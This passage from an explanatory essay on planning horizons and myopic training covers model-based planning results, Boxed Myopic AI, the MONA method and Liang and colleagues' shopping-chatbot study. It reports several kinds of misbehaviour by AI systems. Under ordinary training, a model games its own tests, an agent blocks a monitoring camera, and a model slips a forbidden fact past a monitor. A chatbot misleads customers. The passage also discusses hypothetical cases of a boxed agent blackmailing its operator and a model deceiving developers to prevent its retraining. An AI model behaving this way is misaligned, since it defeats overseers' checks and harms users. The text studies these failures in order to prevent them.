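To choose γ, Jiang and colleagues held back part of the data, built a second model from it, and kept whichever γ did best on that model when judged with γ_eval. This came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data. But the check can only reveal harms that appear in the data. If an action had never occurred in the records, their model assigned it an average reward and an equal probability of leading to each state. An untried action that caused a disaster would therefore have looked ordinary, however far ahead the agent planned.

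Later work replicated and extended the result. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, studied agents that face a series of related tasks. These agents can plan further ahead as they complete more tasks, because each one improves their model of the next. Arumugam and colleagues showed that there are other ways to prevent planner overfitting besides shortening the horizon. Their agents also did better when they planned as if some of their own actions would be random, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to the model's errors, and when they were restricted to simpler policies. These methods don't give late harms less weight, which makes them attractive when harm develops slowly.

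A designer can also let the horizon vary, since a model may be accurate in some situations and useless in others. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to estimate how much error its model would accumulate from each state. When learning values, the agent averaged forecasts of different lengths and gave less weight to lengths with more expected error. In one test, the model was perfect in three rooms of a maze and completely wrong in the fourth. Learning broke down with a fixed horizon. The adaptive agent used short forecasts near the fourth room and long ones elsewhere, and did better than agents with a fixed horizon or no model.

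### Learned world models in 2026

*HaM-World* (2026) tested the effect of planning horizon on simulated robots. It trained a world model with a planner that looked six steps ahead, then changed only the planner's horizon.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon and its return | Return at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 steps, 63.6 | 61.7 | +4.8% |
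| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 steps, 196.2 | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 steps, 150.6 | 126.0 | −16.3% |
| Finger | 254.0 | 6 steps, 254.0 | 36.0 | −85.8% |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. The model's errors were much larger at 20 steps than at 3, but they may not explain all of the decline in performance at longer horizons. The planner tried the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, so it searched longer plans less thoroughly. Reacher had the largest prediction error at 20 steps, but performance fell far more on Finger.

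*ProWorld* (2026) found the same pattern in a system that plans from images. The system reached 66% of its goals with a horizon of 3 steps, 78% with 5, and 60% with 20. Better forecasting methods can extend the useful horizon. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that predict a whole sequence at once instead of feeding each prediction into the next, and they degraded less as the simulated horizon grew.

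Language-model agents often act as their own world models by describing the expected result of each action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that one such web agent, WebDreamer, did worse as its forecasts got longer. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) reports better results when agents adapt how far ahead they imagine. However, *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's own simulation mostly restates what it already believes about each action. If so, asking such an agent to imagine further ahead can bring out only harms it already associates with those actions.

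Singh (2026) reported a more puzzling result in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a system that learns to predict compressed images. Singh compared three trained versions in a simple arena of two rooms joined by a door. The versions that predicted the next step better also planned better when goals were 25 steps away. But when goals were 100 steps away, the least accurate version reached 80% of them and the most accurate reached only 26%.

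"Long" here refers to the distance of the goal. The planner imagined only 25 steps in every case, so this result is not evidence that poor foresight helps in the long run. In a follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) traced the failure to how the planner scored the end of each imagined plan. The score measured similarity to the goal, but it stopped distinguishing between places more than about 80 units away, and beyond about 120 units it could rate moving away as progress. Singh replaced this score with a learned estimate of how many steps remained and left the model unchanged. The most accurate version then reached 98% of goals at both distances. The evidence is limited to one arena and one training run per version. On the original developers' model, the planner reached only 34% of distant goals with the learned score, compared with 70% with a simpler score.

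### A short search for a long objective

Singh's planner reached goals 100 steps away by imagining 25 steps, because its score for the last imagined state reflected the distance still to go. HaM-World's planner works similarly. It adds up the predicted rewards for H steps and then adds

γ^H · V(last imagined state)

where V is a learned value function. A plant agent whose value function reflects wear on the filter can therefore avoid an overdose with a short search.

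Without such an estimate, a short search can amount to a short objective, as it does for Holtman's N-step planner. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) analyses agents that look k steps ahead and count all later rewards as zero. In the worst case, when the important rewards come just after the search ends, the loss grows in proportion to H/(k+1), where H is the length of the episode.

If designers judge an agent by long-term results and shorten its planning only because its model is poor, a better model is a reason to lengthen the planning again. With a perfect model, Jiang and colleagues' planning loss is 0 when γ equals γ_eval. A better model gives an agent whose objective ends at midnight no such reason to look further ahead. Results showing that short planning horizons work well therefore don't show that short objectives are safe. (They also concern a different quantity from Laidlaw,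 Russell and Dragan's effective horizon, which assumes exact rollouts.)

### False promises and true warnings

Planning less far ahead prevents harm most clearly when an agent would otherwise do damage now for a later gain that its model predicts but that may not arrive. Suppose a harsh cleaning would do 10 points of damage to the plant's filter, and the model predicts 20 points of extra output 20 steps later. An agent that does not discount later gains and treats the forecast as certain expects a net gain of 10 points, so it goes ahead. But if the gain arrives only 36% of the time, it averages about 7.2 points, and the cleaning loses about 2.8 points on average. An agent that plans only ten steps ahead counts the damage but not the predicted gain, so it does not do the cleaning.

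The same ten-step horizon also leaves out real dangers. Suppose a heavy dose earns 1 point now and the model predicts a loss of 20 points 20 steps later. If that forecast is also right 36% of the time, the dose loses about 6.2 points on average, so the agent should avoid it even though the forecast is wrong more often than right. An agent that plans ten steps ahead takes the dose because the predicted loss falls outside its horizon.

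A gradual discount handles both cases better than a cutoff. If the agent plans with γ = 0.95, it multiplies each forecast by 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, which is the chance that the forecast is right. It then rejects both the cleaning and the overdose. But this works only if the discount matches the model's reliability. At γ = 0.8, the distant loss counts for only 0.23 points, so the agent takes the heavy dose. Even at γ = 0.95, a warning about next month would count for almost nothing, even if some slow processes, such as wear, are easier to predict than the plant's minute-to-minute behaviour.

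### Ignoring distant gains but heeding distant harms

These examples suggest counting predicted losses further into the future than predicted gains. An agent could, for example, count gains over only the next ten steps but losses as far ahead as its model can predict. It would then refuse both the harsh cleaning and the heavy dose.

The way an agent chooses between plans gives some support to this rule. Suppose one plan in 100 would bring a large distant gain, and the agent's model correctly predicts this but also wrongly predicts the same gain for about five of the others. The agent then chooses from six plans that look excellent, so it is likely to act on a false prediction of gain. A false prediction of harm usually does less damage, because it rules out only one plan and the agent can often find another that is nearly as good.

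The rule can't prevent harms that the model fails to predict. Missing a harm makes a plan look better just as much as imagining a gain does. If 100 plans are harmful and the model independently misses the harm in each with probability 0.05, at least one will almost certainly appear harmless, and a thorough search may well find it.

Too many false warnings can also stop the agent from acting. If the model raises a false alarm on 1% of predicted steps, it will flag 18% of harmless plans over 20 steps and 76% over a day. Unless the agent weighs warnings by how reliable and serious they are, it would reject most useful work. Doing nothing may not avoid the problem, since the model can predict harm from that too.

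The designer also has to decide what counts as a harm. If a failing filter cuts the plant's output from 10 points to 5, an agent rewarded for water delivered receives a smaller gain, which the rule ignores once it is far enough away. An agent penalised for missing water receives a loss of 5, which the rule counts. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best for an ordinary planner, but it can completely change the behaviour of an agent that treats gains and losses differently.

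Finally, an agent can justify present damage by predicting a distant harm as easily as by predicting a distant gain. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the water will be contaminated in 20 steps, which would lose 100 points, and that shutting off the town's supply now would prevent this but lose 10. An agent that gives full weight to distant losses shuts off the supply. Designers could prevent this by letting a predicted harm rule out an action that would cause it, but not justify a different action that does damage now. The agent might then do nothing while real contamination develops, so it would need a way to respond that does little damage, such as alerting an operator who can test the water.

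## How do proposals for myopic training deal with later consequences?

Proposals for myopic training give the agent a short-term objective, so that it has no reason to pursue long-term schemes, and rely on an overseer to judge which of its actions will turn out well. An agent that alerts an operator to possible contamination similarly leaves the hard judgement to a person.

### An agent in a sealed room

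The strictest of these proposals is Boxed Myopic AI. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with one door and a human operator inside. At each step the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise its total reward for the current episode. If the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for any remaining steps.

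The design responds to a general worry about powerful agents that maximise reward. If such an agent could seize control of whatever delivers its reward and stop people from taking it back, it could give itself maximum reward for as long as it ran. It would then have no reason to do the task its designers intended.

The sealed room removes the agent's reason to seek power outside. The agent can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received every reward that counts toward its objective. Even if it knew how to persuade the operator to leave and build a factory that the agent controls, it would have no reason to do so, because the factory would add nothing to its score.

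This argument works only if the agent correctly understands where its reward comes from. The operator types in the rewards, and the computer stores them in memory. An agent might suspect that its reward is really the number in memory, and that it could trick the operator into starting some outside process that later changes that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, everything the agent has seen fits both this theory and the theory that its reward is what the operator types.

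### What the proof assumes

The agent in this proposal keeps a large set of models of the world, gives each one a probability, and updates the probabilities as it gains experience. In most episodes it plans with the most probable model. In the others, a human mentor chooses the actions and the agent learns from the results. The more the agent expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control.

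Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of the agent handing over to the mentor falls toward 0. If this chance is p in some episode, the agent's expected information gain is at least proportional to p². The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so the sum of these squares over all episodes must be finite. They also prove that the agent's predictions become accurate and that it eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

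These results assume that the agent's set of models includes the true one. Designers could ensure this by including every computable model, but nobody could run the resulting algorithm, since it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. The proposal is theoretical, though it might guide practical designs later.

To make the agent settle on the harmless theory of its reward, the researchers penalise models that use a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens has to keep track only of the room, so it needs less memory than a model in which outside events affect the episode's reward. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's starting probability by β, a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts out about a million times less probable, other things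 being equal. If the two predict equally well, experience doesn't change that ratio.

The safety theorem states that by making β small enough, designers can make the agent as likely as they want, short of certainty, to eventually use only harmless models. The proof assumes that every harmful model accurate enough to compete needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for early evidence on this assumption in a public ranking of simulated agents. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median. These networks were 8 to 24 units wide in tasks with two to four numbers describing the state, and 400 and 1,600 units wide in the two tasks with 24 such numbers. Larger environments therefore seem to need more memory, but the tasks were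 unrelated, whereas the assumption is about the same room with and without the world around it.

The theorem also gives no guarantee about the agent's behaviour before it settles on a harmless model. Cohen and colleagues expect intuitively, but do not prove, that well before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, it will learn that opening the door ends its reward.

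### What the operator carries out of the room

The room keeps the agent from acting on the world directly, but the operator eventually leaves and may act on the agent's advice. Suppose a water company asks the boxed agent for a dosing plan. The agent gets full reward for any plan that convinces the operator, even one with an unnoticed flaw that will ruin the filters within a year. Cohen and colleagues say that correctness matters to the agent only as far as the operator can recognise it.

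They don't consider this failure dangerous, because people can respond to it by trial and error. If a solution turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can go into the room and ask for a new one. In the next episode, the team can ask for the best argument that the new solution will fail. This could work well for faults that show up quickly and do little damage, but a plan that slowly pollutes a river might cause lasting harm before anyone learned enough to ask the right question.

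Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. But it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This defence works well against a known threat, but it doesn't help an operator who follows harmful advice in good faith, and an operator who never acted on the agent's advice would have little use for it.

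The 2021 paper describes two variants meant to produce answers that are both correct and convincing. In one, two agents in the same room argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. Each agent then has a reason to point out flaws in the other's case, including delayed harms the operator would otherwise miss.

The other variant has no reward. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and states how likely it is. The agent tries to maximise the logarithm of the probability that the operator gives to what happens. An operator who gives 90% to an event that happens scores about −0.11, and one who gives 50% scores about −0.69. The agent estimates how events will turn out from a log of earlier events, which it treats as beyond its influence. This agent would gain by making the operator's forecast of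 whether a dosing plan would ruin the filters within a year more accurate, but only if the operator were asked that question.

### Approval instead of results

A sealed room suits an agent that only gives advice. For agents that act in the world, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent takes the action it expects its overseer to rate most highly after careful thought. Because it chooses actions by expected approval rather than by how well they would achieve a goal, it has no reason to take a useful action that its overseer would reject.

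Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a similar idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) and tested it at Google DeepMind. MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have caught. The overseer may see nothing wrong with either step.

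An ordinary agent chooses an action a in state s to maximise its reward for that action plus all the reward it can expect afterwards. A MONA agent instead maximises

R_I(s, a) + R_A(s, a)

where R_I is the immediate reward and R_A is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the earlier dosing example, an overseer who foresees the clogging might give the heavy dose an approval of −1.8, which lowers its total from 2 points to 0.2, below the normal dose's 1.

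The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. The overseer can take a long time to decide, consult other people, or ask the agent to explain why the action is a good idea, though asking makes it easier for the agent to win approval with a misleading explanation. Once the overseer has decided, later results in the episode don't change the reward for that action.

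### What a MONA agent has reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues use the earlier test, which looks for causal paths from an agent's action to its reward, to prove which states and rewards a MONA agent has an incentive to control. For each action, these paths run through the state it directly affects and end at the action's immediate and approval rewards. The agent therefore has an incentive to control that state and those two rewards, but no later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward until the end of the episode.

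By this theorem, a MONA agent gains nothing by disabling a sensor now to collect more reward later, but it also gains nothing by protecting a filter for that purpose, even if the reward would come at the next step of the same episode. Only the overseer's approval can give it a reason to protect the filter.

The agent also keeps an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a bad action look promising. The theorem is about incentives and doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model might have acquired habits or aims before this training that lead it to hack its reward anyway.

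How well a MONA agent can perform depends on the overseer's approval. If the overseer can perfectly estimate how much reward the best possible policy would collect after each action, the agent acts optimally. This is another form of Ngo's argument that a short-sighted agent can learn from Q-values. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval is the reward an imperfect expert would collect by taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. This is because the expert's own choice is always among the agent's options, and the agent picks something else only when that looks better. A method that only imitated the expert could at best match the expert's performance.

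### Between one step and the whole episode

Designers can also choose a horizon between MONA's single step and the full episode used in ordinary reinforcement learning. With M-step optimisation, the agent optimises for its rewards over the next M steps and the overseer's approval at the end of them.

A longer horizon usually, but not always, makes the agent more capable and gives it more room for multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues describe a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. The two-step agent does worse because the option that looks best over two steps leads to a large loss right afterwards, while the one-step agent's choice happens to be the best overall.

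An agent with a horizon of M steps can still carry out a hack that takes longer than M steps if the preparation also pays off within the horizon. The agent is then already partway through the hack before it has any reason to complete it. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

The length of each step also matters, since a step can be one line of code or a whole program. The proposals recommend steps small enough that the overseer can judge them accurately and no single step is unacceptably dangerous. This condition is hard to meet when damage builds up slowly, because a single overdose may look harmless in itself.

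### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output. Another language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. Gemini then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

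The researchers trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA. Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that under ordinary training the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests, whereas under MONA each step was reinforced only by its own reward. (They also told the model in the prompt that it was a bad programmer, because it could already solve the problems too well for training to show much improvement.)

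After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was cheating consistently. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, which passed every test and was shorter than a program that sorts. Later in training it often wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

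The overseer in this experiment ignored how well the tests covered the problem. MONA kept the model from exploiting this, but didn't give it a reason to write thorough tests. The model seems to have written reasonably varied tests because it already tended to do so before training, and nothing in training discouraged this. If a model tends to do careless work on a task before training, MONA could likewise leave that tendency in place.

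MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into one step. Once the model has written its tests, it could write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. This hack needs no preparation in the first step, so the reward for the program can reinforce it.

### Blocking the camera

The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a small grid, usually 4×4, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Since the step penalty totals at most half a point, the second box is always worth the extra moves.

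The researchers computed a policy that pushes in exactly one box and used that policy's value function as the approval reward. They added random noise to imitate an overseer with poorer judgement, and varied the agent's horizon from 1 step to 50.

With perfect approval, the one-step agent pushed in one box as intended. Agents with longer horizons increasingly learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, an agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizon it usually succeeded without cheating, even when the approval was very noisy. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, though they cheated less than agents with very noisy approval.

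Other versions of the experiment supported the same explanation. When the agent needed several boxes to block the camera, it learned to cheat only at longer horizons. MONA also worked with a neural network trained by PPO. In one test, the network always blocked the camera at the start, and MONA trained it to stop. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives and doesn't merely keep it from discovering how to cheat.

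In a third experiment, with simulated loan applications, a language model given ordinary training learned to get a forbidden fact past a monitor, but one trained with MONA did not. An experiment with agents bidding in auctions was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected the agents to learn to collude under ordinary training, but the agents ended up bidding competitively under both methods.

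### When approval depends on results

An overseer could try to make approval more accurate by looking at what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. After the agent's first step, they had a frozen model (one that training no longer changed) finish the task, and used its score as the approval for that step. The unwanted behaviour came back, because the agent learned to write its first step in a way that led the frozen model to the highest-scoring answer.

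The agent still optimised only one step at a time, but its reward now depended on results. It therefore had an incentive to influence those results by any means that worked, even if a person would not have understood or approved of them. MONA's protection thus comes from leaving results out of the approval.

Leaving out later consequences also means the agent can't learn from unexpected harm. Suppose the overseer at the water plant doesn't know that heavy doses clog the filter, and gives both doses an approval of 0. The heavy dose then totals 2 points and the normal one 1, so a MONA agent keeps choosing the heavy dose however often the filter clogs. An agent with ordinary training and γ at 0.99 would eventually learn, without being told, that heavy doses lead to a loss eight hours later, and would stop choosing them.

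| | Harm that lowers reward later in the same episode | Harm that arrives after the episode |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer foresees it | Both ordinary training and MONA can teach the agent to avoid it. | MONA can teach the agent to avoid it. So can ordinary training, if its reward includes the overseer's judgement. |
| The overseer does not foresee it | Ordinary training can teach the agent to avoid it. MONA can't. | Neither gives the agent a reason to avoid it. |

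Under MONA, an agent avoids distant harm only as far as its overseer foresees it, apart from any good habits it already has. If a filter clogs, the overseer can lower the approval for heavy doses the next day. But someone has to notice the damage and trace it to the action that caused it. Ordinary training does this automatically for losses within the episode.

### Six ways to construct approval

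Farquhar and colleagues list six ways for an overseer to arrive at an approval reward, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves actions that would help with that. The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. The main experiments used this method, and the researchers expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
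3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. The predictor might correctly forecast a high score without mentioning that the agent will get it by cheating.
4. The overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulator, or in the real environment, and bases the approval on the resulting reward. The agent may then gain by nudging the overseer into completing a hack without realising it.
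5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator. This gives it much the same incentives as ordinary training, except that it can't learn hacks that depend on something the simulator leaves out.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer calculates the approval just as ordinary reinforcement learning would. MONA then has no advantage left.

This order ranks the methods by how well they prevent multi-step reward hacking. The order is partly reversed for harm that the overseer doesn't foresee. An overseer who knows nothing about clogging will approve heavy doses however long they think, but a simulated day at the plant would reveal the problem. Designers who want the agent to learn from surprises have to base its reward partly on results, which restores some of the incentive to manipulate them. The simulation also has to run long enough for the harm to appear, and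 the reward has to count that harm.

### Whether current systems need it

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025. They considered those agents too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify the likely loss of performance. A MONA agent doesn't learn strategies that its overseer can't understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. Their example of an excellent one is the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who judged the move in advance would probably not have approved it.

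For less advanced systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend trying better monitoring first, but warn against rewarding an agent for getting past the monitor. They imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software. If a scanner detects the software and training penalises the agent, an ordinary agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent gains no approval by compressing the code, even if the overseer never thought of that trick. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They suggest that MONA may be worth its drawbacks even for less advanced systems if designers can't tolerate a few disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

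### Ngo and Shah on predicting outcomes

Much of the disagreement over MONA goes back to 2020, when Ngo argued against myopic training and Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, replied. They agreed that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic thinking, but disagreed about whether an overseer can judge actions well without predicting their outcomes.

Ngo thought that an overseer of a highly capable agent would have to predict outcomes. Suppose an agent sends an email. Under myopic training, the overseer must decide at once whether that was a good idea. Under ordinary training, the overseer can give it no reward for now and reward the agent when a helpful answer arrives. People find it fairly natural to say which outcomes are good, Ngo argued, and hard to say how much each step contributes to them. (An overseer could also wait and score every action after seeing how things went, but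 that lets results back into the reward.)

Shah replied that people mostly decide by habits and rules of thumb, and think through the consequences only when something is new. Most people, for example, don't calculate the results before rejecting the idea of killing one person to give their organs to five others. Under any method, someone has to predict very distant effects, and Shah preferred not to leave this to an agent whose idea of a good outcome might be wrong.

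Shah also expected overseers to be more capable than the agents they train. An overseer might be a person working with several AI systems, a combination too slow to do the agent's job but good at judging its work. The agent could still surprise people, as long as such an overseer could have come up with the same ideas. Ngo accepted that this was possible in principle, but wanted to know how the overseer would get that ability.

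Ngo's strongest objection was that good predictions can reintroduce manipulation. An agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time, planning to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, is persuaded by the propaganda in that prediction, and gives the paragraph extra approval. A vaguer prediction might leave out the persuasive details, but Ngo doubted that it would be good enough to train an agent for difficult work. For example, an overseer can't reward an agent for choosing the right bolt for a rocket without predicting in some detail what the rocket will need.

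The loan experiment gives this objection some support, since approval based on a simulated continuation brought back the unwanted behaviour. The test-writing experiment supports Shah's side. Its overseer judged tests by whether they were valid and correct, without predicting the program that would follow, and the model still became a better programmer. But these were easy problems, and there may be no equivalent checklist for work where even experts don't know what a good step looks like.

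### Small errors in approval and in reward

Shah preferred approval mainly because small errors in it are less likely to encourage a catastrophe. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. A person who had to approve each action would have rejected this. More generally, Shah argued that many simple rewards give an agent a reason to gain power, because power helps it collect more of almost anything, while approval does so only if the overseer approves of gaining power.

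Ngo replied that an overseer who wants results will approve of whatever leads to them. If more power would bring in more berries, an overseer who scores actions by expected berries will reward steps toward power. The overseer could notice the danger and disapprove, but so could a person who sets rewards. Ngo also questioned how to measure a "small" error, because a single mistake in how an overseer judges actions can distort the approval of many actions at once.

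Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and the overseer wrongly approves each step with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, the overseer approves the whole plan about once in ten billion attempts. If the errors all come from one false belief that the overseer holds with probability 0.1, that rises to once in ten. Shah's argument is therefore strongest for long schemes in which each step gives the overseer an independent chance to object.

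Harm from neglect often takes only one step, such as a heavy dose, so even independent errors give little protection. An overseer who doesn't know that heavy doses cause wear will also approve of them every day. Shah was comparing the risks of catastrophe. Approval may make an agent much less likely to seize power without making it any better at protecting next year's filters.

### A reproduction with learned approval

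In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues could calculate approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Designers of real agents have no such policy and would probably need to train a model to predict approval from examples. *MONA* did not settle which ways of constructing approval work best in practice.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) uses DeepMind's published code to reproduce, with PPO, the main result that ordinary training leads to reward hacking and MONA avoids it. It then replaces the perfect approval with learned versions and provides tools for varying the method, the horizon, the amount of data, and the calibration of the approval scores. So far, the agents with learned approval are less capable than those with perfect approval.

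This test is modest because it covers only the gridworld. The language-model experiments are harder to reproduce because DeepMind did not release the details of their reinforcement learning. Still, the loss of capability appeared in a task with one simple goal and few possible moves, where an overseer has far less to foresee than at a water plant.

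## Does training on short episodes make a model indifferent to what follows?

Developers have trained chat models to be harmless largely on short exchanges with users, yet they want the models to avoid causing harm even decades later. Carlsmith gives the example of a bomb that won't go off for ten years. If training on short episodes made models indifferent to everything afterwards, it could not produce this kind of harmlessness. But a model that does care about the distant future may be dangerous in another way. Carlsmith thinks that training for long-term goals makes scheming more likely, whether the episodes are long or are short but designed to instil long-term aims.

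### Refusing to cause harm and working to prevent it

Two models could have different reasons for giving the same refusal to a user who asks how to build a bomb. One follows a rule against giving any answer that it predicts will get people killed, no matter how far in the future. The other has the goal of minimizing deaths from bombings over the next ten years.

Now suppose the developers plan to retrain the model to answer more chemistry questions, and the model expects this to lead to three extra deaths over the decade. It could prevent the retraining by deceiving the developers about its current behaviour. The second model's goal favours the deception, because it would save three lives. The first model's rule, like the rule against lying described earlier, covers only the answers the model gives now, so it gives the model no reason to deceive anyone.

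A model can therefore, in principle, follow a rule against causing distant harm without having a goal for the distant future. Such a rule covers harm the model causes, even if it is deferred, but not harm that other people cause. An agent running a plant under this rule would not overdose the filters, but it would have no reason to mention a leaking valve that it had nothing to do with. Most operators would want it to report the leak, and each such duty they add makes the rule a little more like a goal.

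A rule against every action the model expects to lead to deaths would require it to resist retraining in this example, because cooperating is also an action and the model expects deaths to follow. To avoid this, developers would have to distinguish causing a harm from allowing one, or add a higher-priority rule against resisting retraining.

A goal with a time limit might be a compromise. Carlsmith points out that companies have strong reasons to want AIs that pursue profit over the next year, but not AIs that try to influence the galaxies in the year five trillion. Still, a year gives a model plenty of time to scheme if its developers release it within a month.

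### Ratings before and after the purchase

Liang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that short-term feedback can lead a model to neglect later harm. In their simulated shop, a chatbot trained on how satisfied customers were at the end of a conversation learned to sell them unsuitable products.

The simulated customer compared pairs of conversations, and the chatbot learned from 10,000 of these comparisons. In one version, the customer judged the conversations as soon as they ended, and in the other, it judged them only after learning something about how the purchase had turned out.

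The researchers trained the chatbot, Llama-2-7B, with both PPO and DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons. Satisfaction in the table runs from −1 to 1, and true utility uses the earlier scale, where buying nothing counts as 0.

| Training method | When the customer rated | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
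| DPO | At once | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings left customers almost perfectly satisfied but worse off than if they had bought nothing. PPO, which keeps generating new conversations and reinforcing those that score well, left them worse off than DPO did.

The researchers then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Before learning whether their product met their requirements, people rated the version trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the other 3.69. Afterwards, they rated them 2.65 and 3.71. The researchers also measured regret by letting buyers return the product, and the regret rate was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second.

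Both kinds of training used only the shop, but their effects also spread beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, where higher scores are better, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.50 after training on ratings with hindsight.

The conversations were equally short in both versions of this experiment, so it doesn't show that short episodes cause neglect. The versions differed in how much the customer knew when giving the rating. A customer who had seen the chatbot's table of product features could have caught a false claim about a television's resolution without waiting for a purchase. Waiting helps here mainly because the customer learns what the chatbot had hidden. An overseer who already knows the relevant facts might therefore prevent this kind of harm with immediate feedback, while one who doesn't would have to wait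 for the outcome or simulate it.

A simulated outcome also has a horizon of its own. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees the outcome N steps ahead, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. Without the factor γ^(N+1), this is the largest difference that two policies could ever have, so γ^(N+1) is the share of it that may remain unseen. For the water plant at γ = 0.99, a simulated day leaves up to 23% unseen and a simulated week only about 0.004%. But this is reassuring only because such heavy discounting gives almost no weight to what happens after a week. At γ = 0.99984, the value at which a reward 30 days away keeps half its weight, a simulated week leaves up to 85% unseen.

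Farquhar and colleagues object to feedback after the fact for a different reason: an agent gains by influencing any results its reward depends on. Liang and colleagues reduce this danger by keeping the chatbot's claims out of the simulation.

The chatbot can still influence which product the customer buys, which is harmless in a shop because its job is to guide people to suitable products. But if a simulator overrated some options, a chatbot could get more reward by steering people towards them. The simulator didn't need to be very accurate in this experiment. When the researchers used the chatbot's own, much smaller model to simulate outcomes, true utility under PPO was 0.12 instead of 0.18. They expect harder cases, where effects unfold in many stages over a long time, to need simulations that adapt to the situation.

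### How a longer goal can come from short training

Training on short episodes can also give a model a goal that extends past the episode. If each of a plant agent's training episodes ends at midnight, "keep the water clean" and "keep the water clean until midnight" earn the same reward. The first goal is simpler because it needs no deadline, so a learning process that favours simple solutions might settle on it. A language model may also pick up long-term aims by imitating the people in its training text, who plan for years ahead.

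The same routes might lead a model trained on short chats to care about a bomb that goes off in ten years, but they don't guarantee that the goal will be good.

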